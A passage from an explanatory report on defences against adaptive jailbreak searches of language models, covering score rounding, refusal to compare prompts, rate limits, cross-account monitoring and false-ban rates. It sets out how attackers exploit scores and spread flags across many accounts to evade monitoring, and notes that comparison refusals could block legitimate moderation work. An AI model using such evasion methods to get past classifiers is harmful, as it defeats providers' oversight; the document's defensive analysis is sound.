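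Unlike a noisy score, a rounded score doesn't change when the attacker repeats the query. If the provider rounds log-probabilities to the nearest 0.5, two prompts on the same step get the same score. The attacker then has to find a change large enough to reach the next step, as in the Jump functions, where the searcher had to make several corrections at once. A rise from 0.1% to 10% still crosses about nine steps, so the scores would still give the attacker some guidance. For honest users, rounding changes a probability by at most a factor of 1.28, which many applications could accept. Rounding therefore looks like a better compromise than noise in theory, but none of the jailbreak experiments described here tested it.

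### Refusing to compare prompts

The strongest evidence for this defence is that Zhang and colleagues' attack failed completely on GPT-4o mini, which consistently refused to compare jailbreak prompts. Claude is a deployed example of the same approach, since it refuses requests to write out its reasoning because of what the answers would reveal.

The defence works only if the model refuses comparisons consistently. Refusing nine in ten at random would make a search take about ten times as many queries but would not stop it. The defence protects only against searches that rely on the target's own judgement. It doesn't limit what an attacker can learn from ordinary refusals, and it doesn't protect a separate classifier.

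The defence proposed by Zhang and colleagues would mostly burden people who test and moderate AI systems. A company might ask a model which of two user prompts looks more like an attack, so that its staff can review that one first. That request closely resembles the attacker's, and a model trained to refuse the attacker's request will sometimes refuse the company's. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often this would happen.

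### Rate limits

A rate limit makes a search take longer but doesn't change how many queries it needs. At one query per second, 660,000 queries take about 7.6 days. At 1,000 queries a day, they take 660 days, by which time the provider will probably have replaced the model. But the attack on GPT-4.1 mini needed an average of 4.9 queries, and no limit that allows an ordinary conversation would prevent that. Rate limits are useful when other safeguards already force an attacker to make many queries.

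A provider can also limit only the most informative output. Google once had a separate daily cap on requests for log-probabilities. A developer in the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level* reached it after three calls and described the feature as unusable. At three calls a day, a search that needs 200 scores would take 67 days, so an attacker would do better to use only the model's text. A cap that low is almost the same as withdrawing the feature. A somewhat higher one could still suit a developer inspecting a few answers, but not one who needs a score for every customer.

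### Monitoring across many queries

A classifier that examines each exchange separately treats the 300,000th attempt like the first. The UK AI Security Institute recommends that providers also look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges, because improving the classifier alone may not stop an attacker who can keep learning from it. This monitoring affects $F$, the number of flags, which is the most expensive part of the search in the example above.

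The argument for monitoring is based more on reasoning than on tests. The institute notes that its accounts were exempt from bans, and that ordinary accounts would probably have been banned after repeated flags, so the February figures measure how long the search takes without this defence. Anthropic and OpenAI have added protections against this attack, but the institute didn't report how well they work.

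Monitoring also has to detect the search while it is under way, because a finished jailbreak gets past the classifier and produces few or no flags when used.

### False bans

Classifiers also flag innocent requests, so a provider that closes accounts too readily will shut out honest customers. Cunningham and colleagues set one classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. The table applies that rate to two kinds of customer and an invented rate of 2% to a virology student, whose questions often resemble forbidden ones. The calculation treats every refusal as a flag and errors as independent.

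| Customer | Requests per month | Expected false flags | Chance of at least 10 | Chance of at least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 9 million | Practically none |
| Virology student | 1,000 | 20 | 99.5% | Practically none |
| App serving many people | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Practically certain | Practically certain |

A limit of ten flags a month would almost never affect the ordinary user but would almost always close the student's account. A limit of 100 would spare both, but false flags alone would bring the app to that limit in about three days.

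Providers have begun to address the app's problem by asking developers to label each request with an anonymous code for the person who made it. OpenAI calls this a safety identifier. Google Cloud made a similar label generally available on 11 November 2026, and said it helps prevent enforcement against a customer's entire project when one user breaks the rules. If the app's million requests come from 10,000 people, each person can expect only 0.1 false flags a month. But the label is optional in OpenAI's interface, and the provider relies on the developer to apply it correctly.

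It doesn't help the student, whose flags do come from one person. The provider could review such accounts by hand, or approve some customers in advance for sensitive work. Google and OpenAI both have special access programmes for cybersecurity. But approval takes time, and may be harder for a student to get than for a company.

### Searches spread over many accounts

Counting flags per account works poorly when an attacker uses many accounts. In the example, the attacker's 330,000 flags are spread over 33,000 accounts. That is ten per account, half as many as the honest student gets in a month. Any per-account flag limit low enough to stop the attacker would also stop the student.

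The provider then has to recognize that the accounts belong together. Unusually similar prompts from different accounts are some evidence of this, because each prompt in an adaptive search is usually a variation on an earlier one. But honest users' prompts can also be alike, since every customer of an app may send the same hidden instructions, and thousands of people may copy a popular prompt from the same website. Similarity is more suspicious when the classifier has also flagged the prompts, although it could also flag a popular prompt on a sensitive subject.

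Attackers are also very rare among a large provider's customers. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, 3,300 of which belong to one search, and its monitoring system flags all 3,300 along with one in every 10,000 honest accounts. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would close about 10,000 honest ones, and about three in four closures would be mistakes. To keep mistakes below one closure in ten, the system could flag no more than about one honest account in 270,000.
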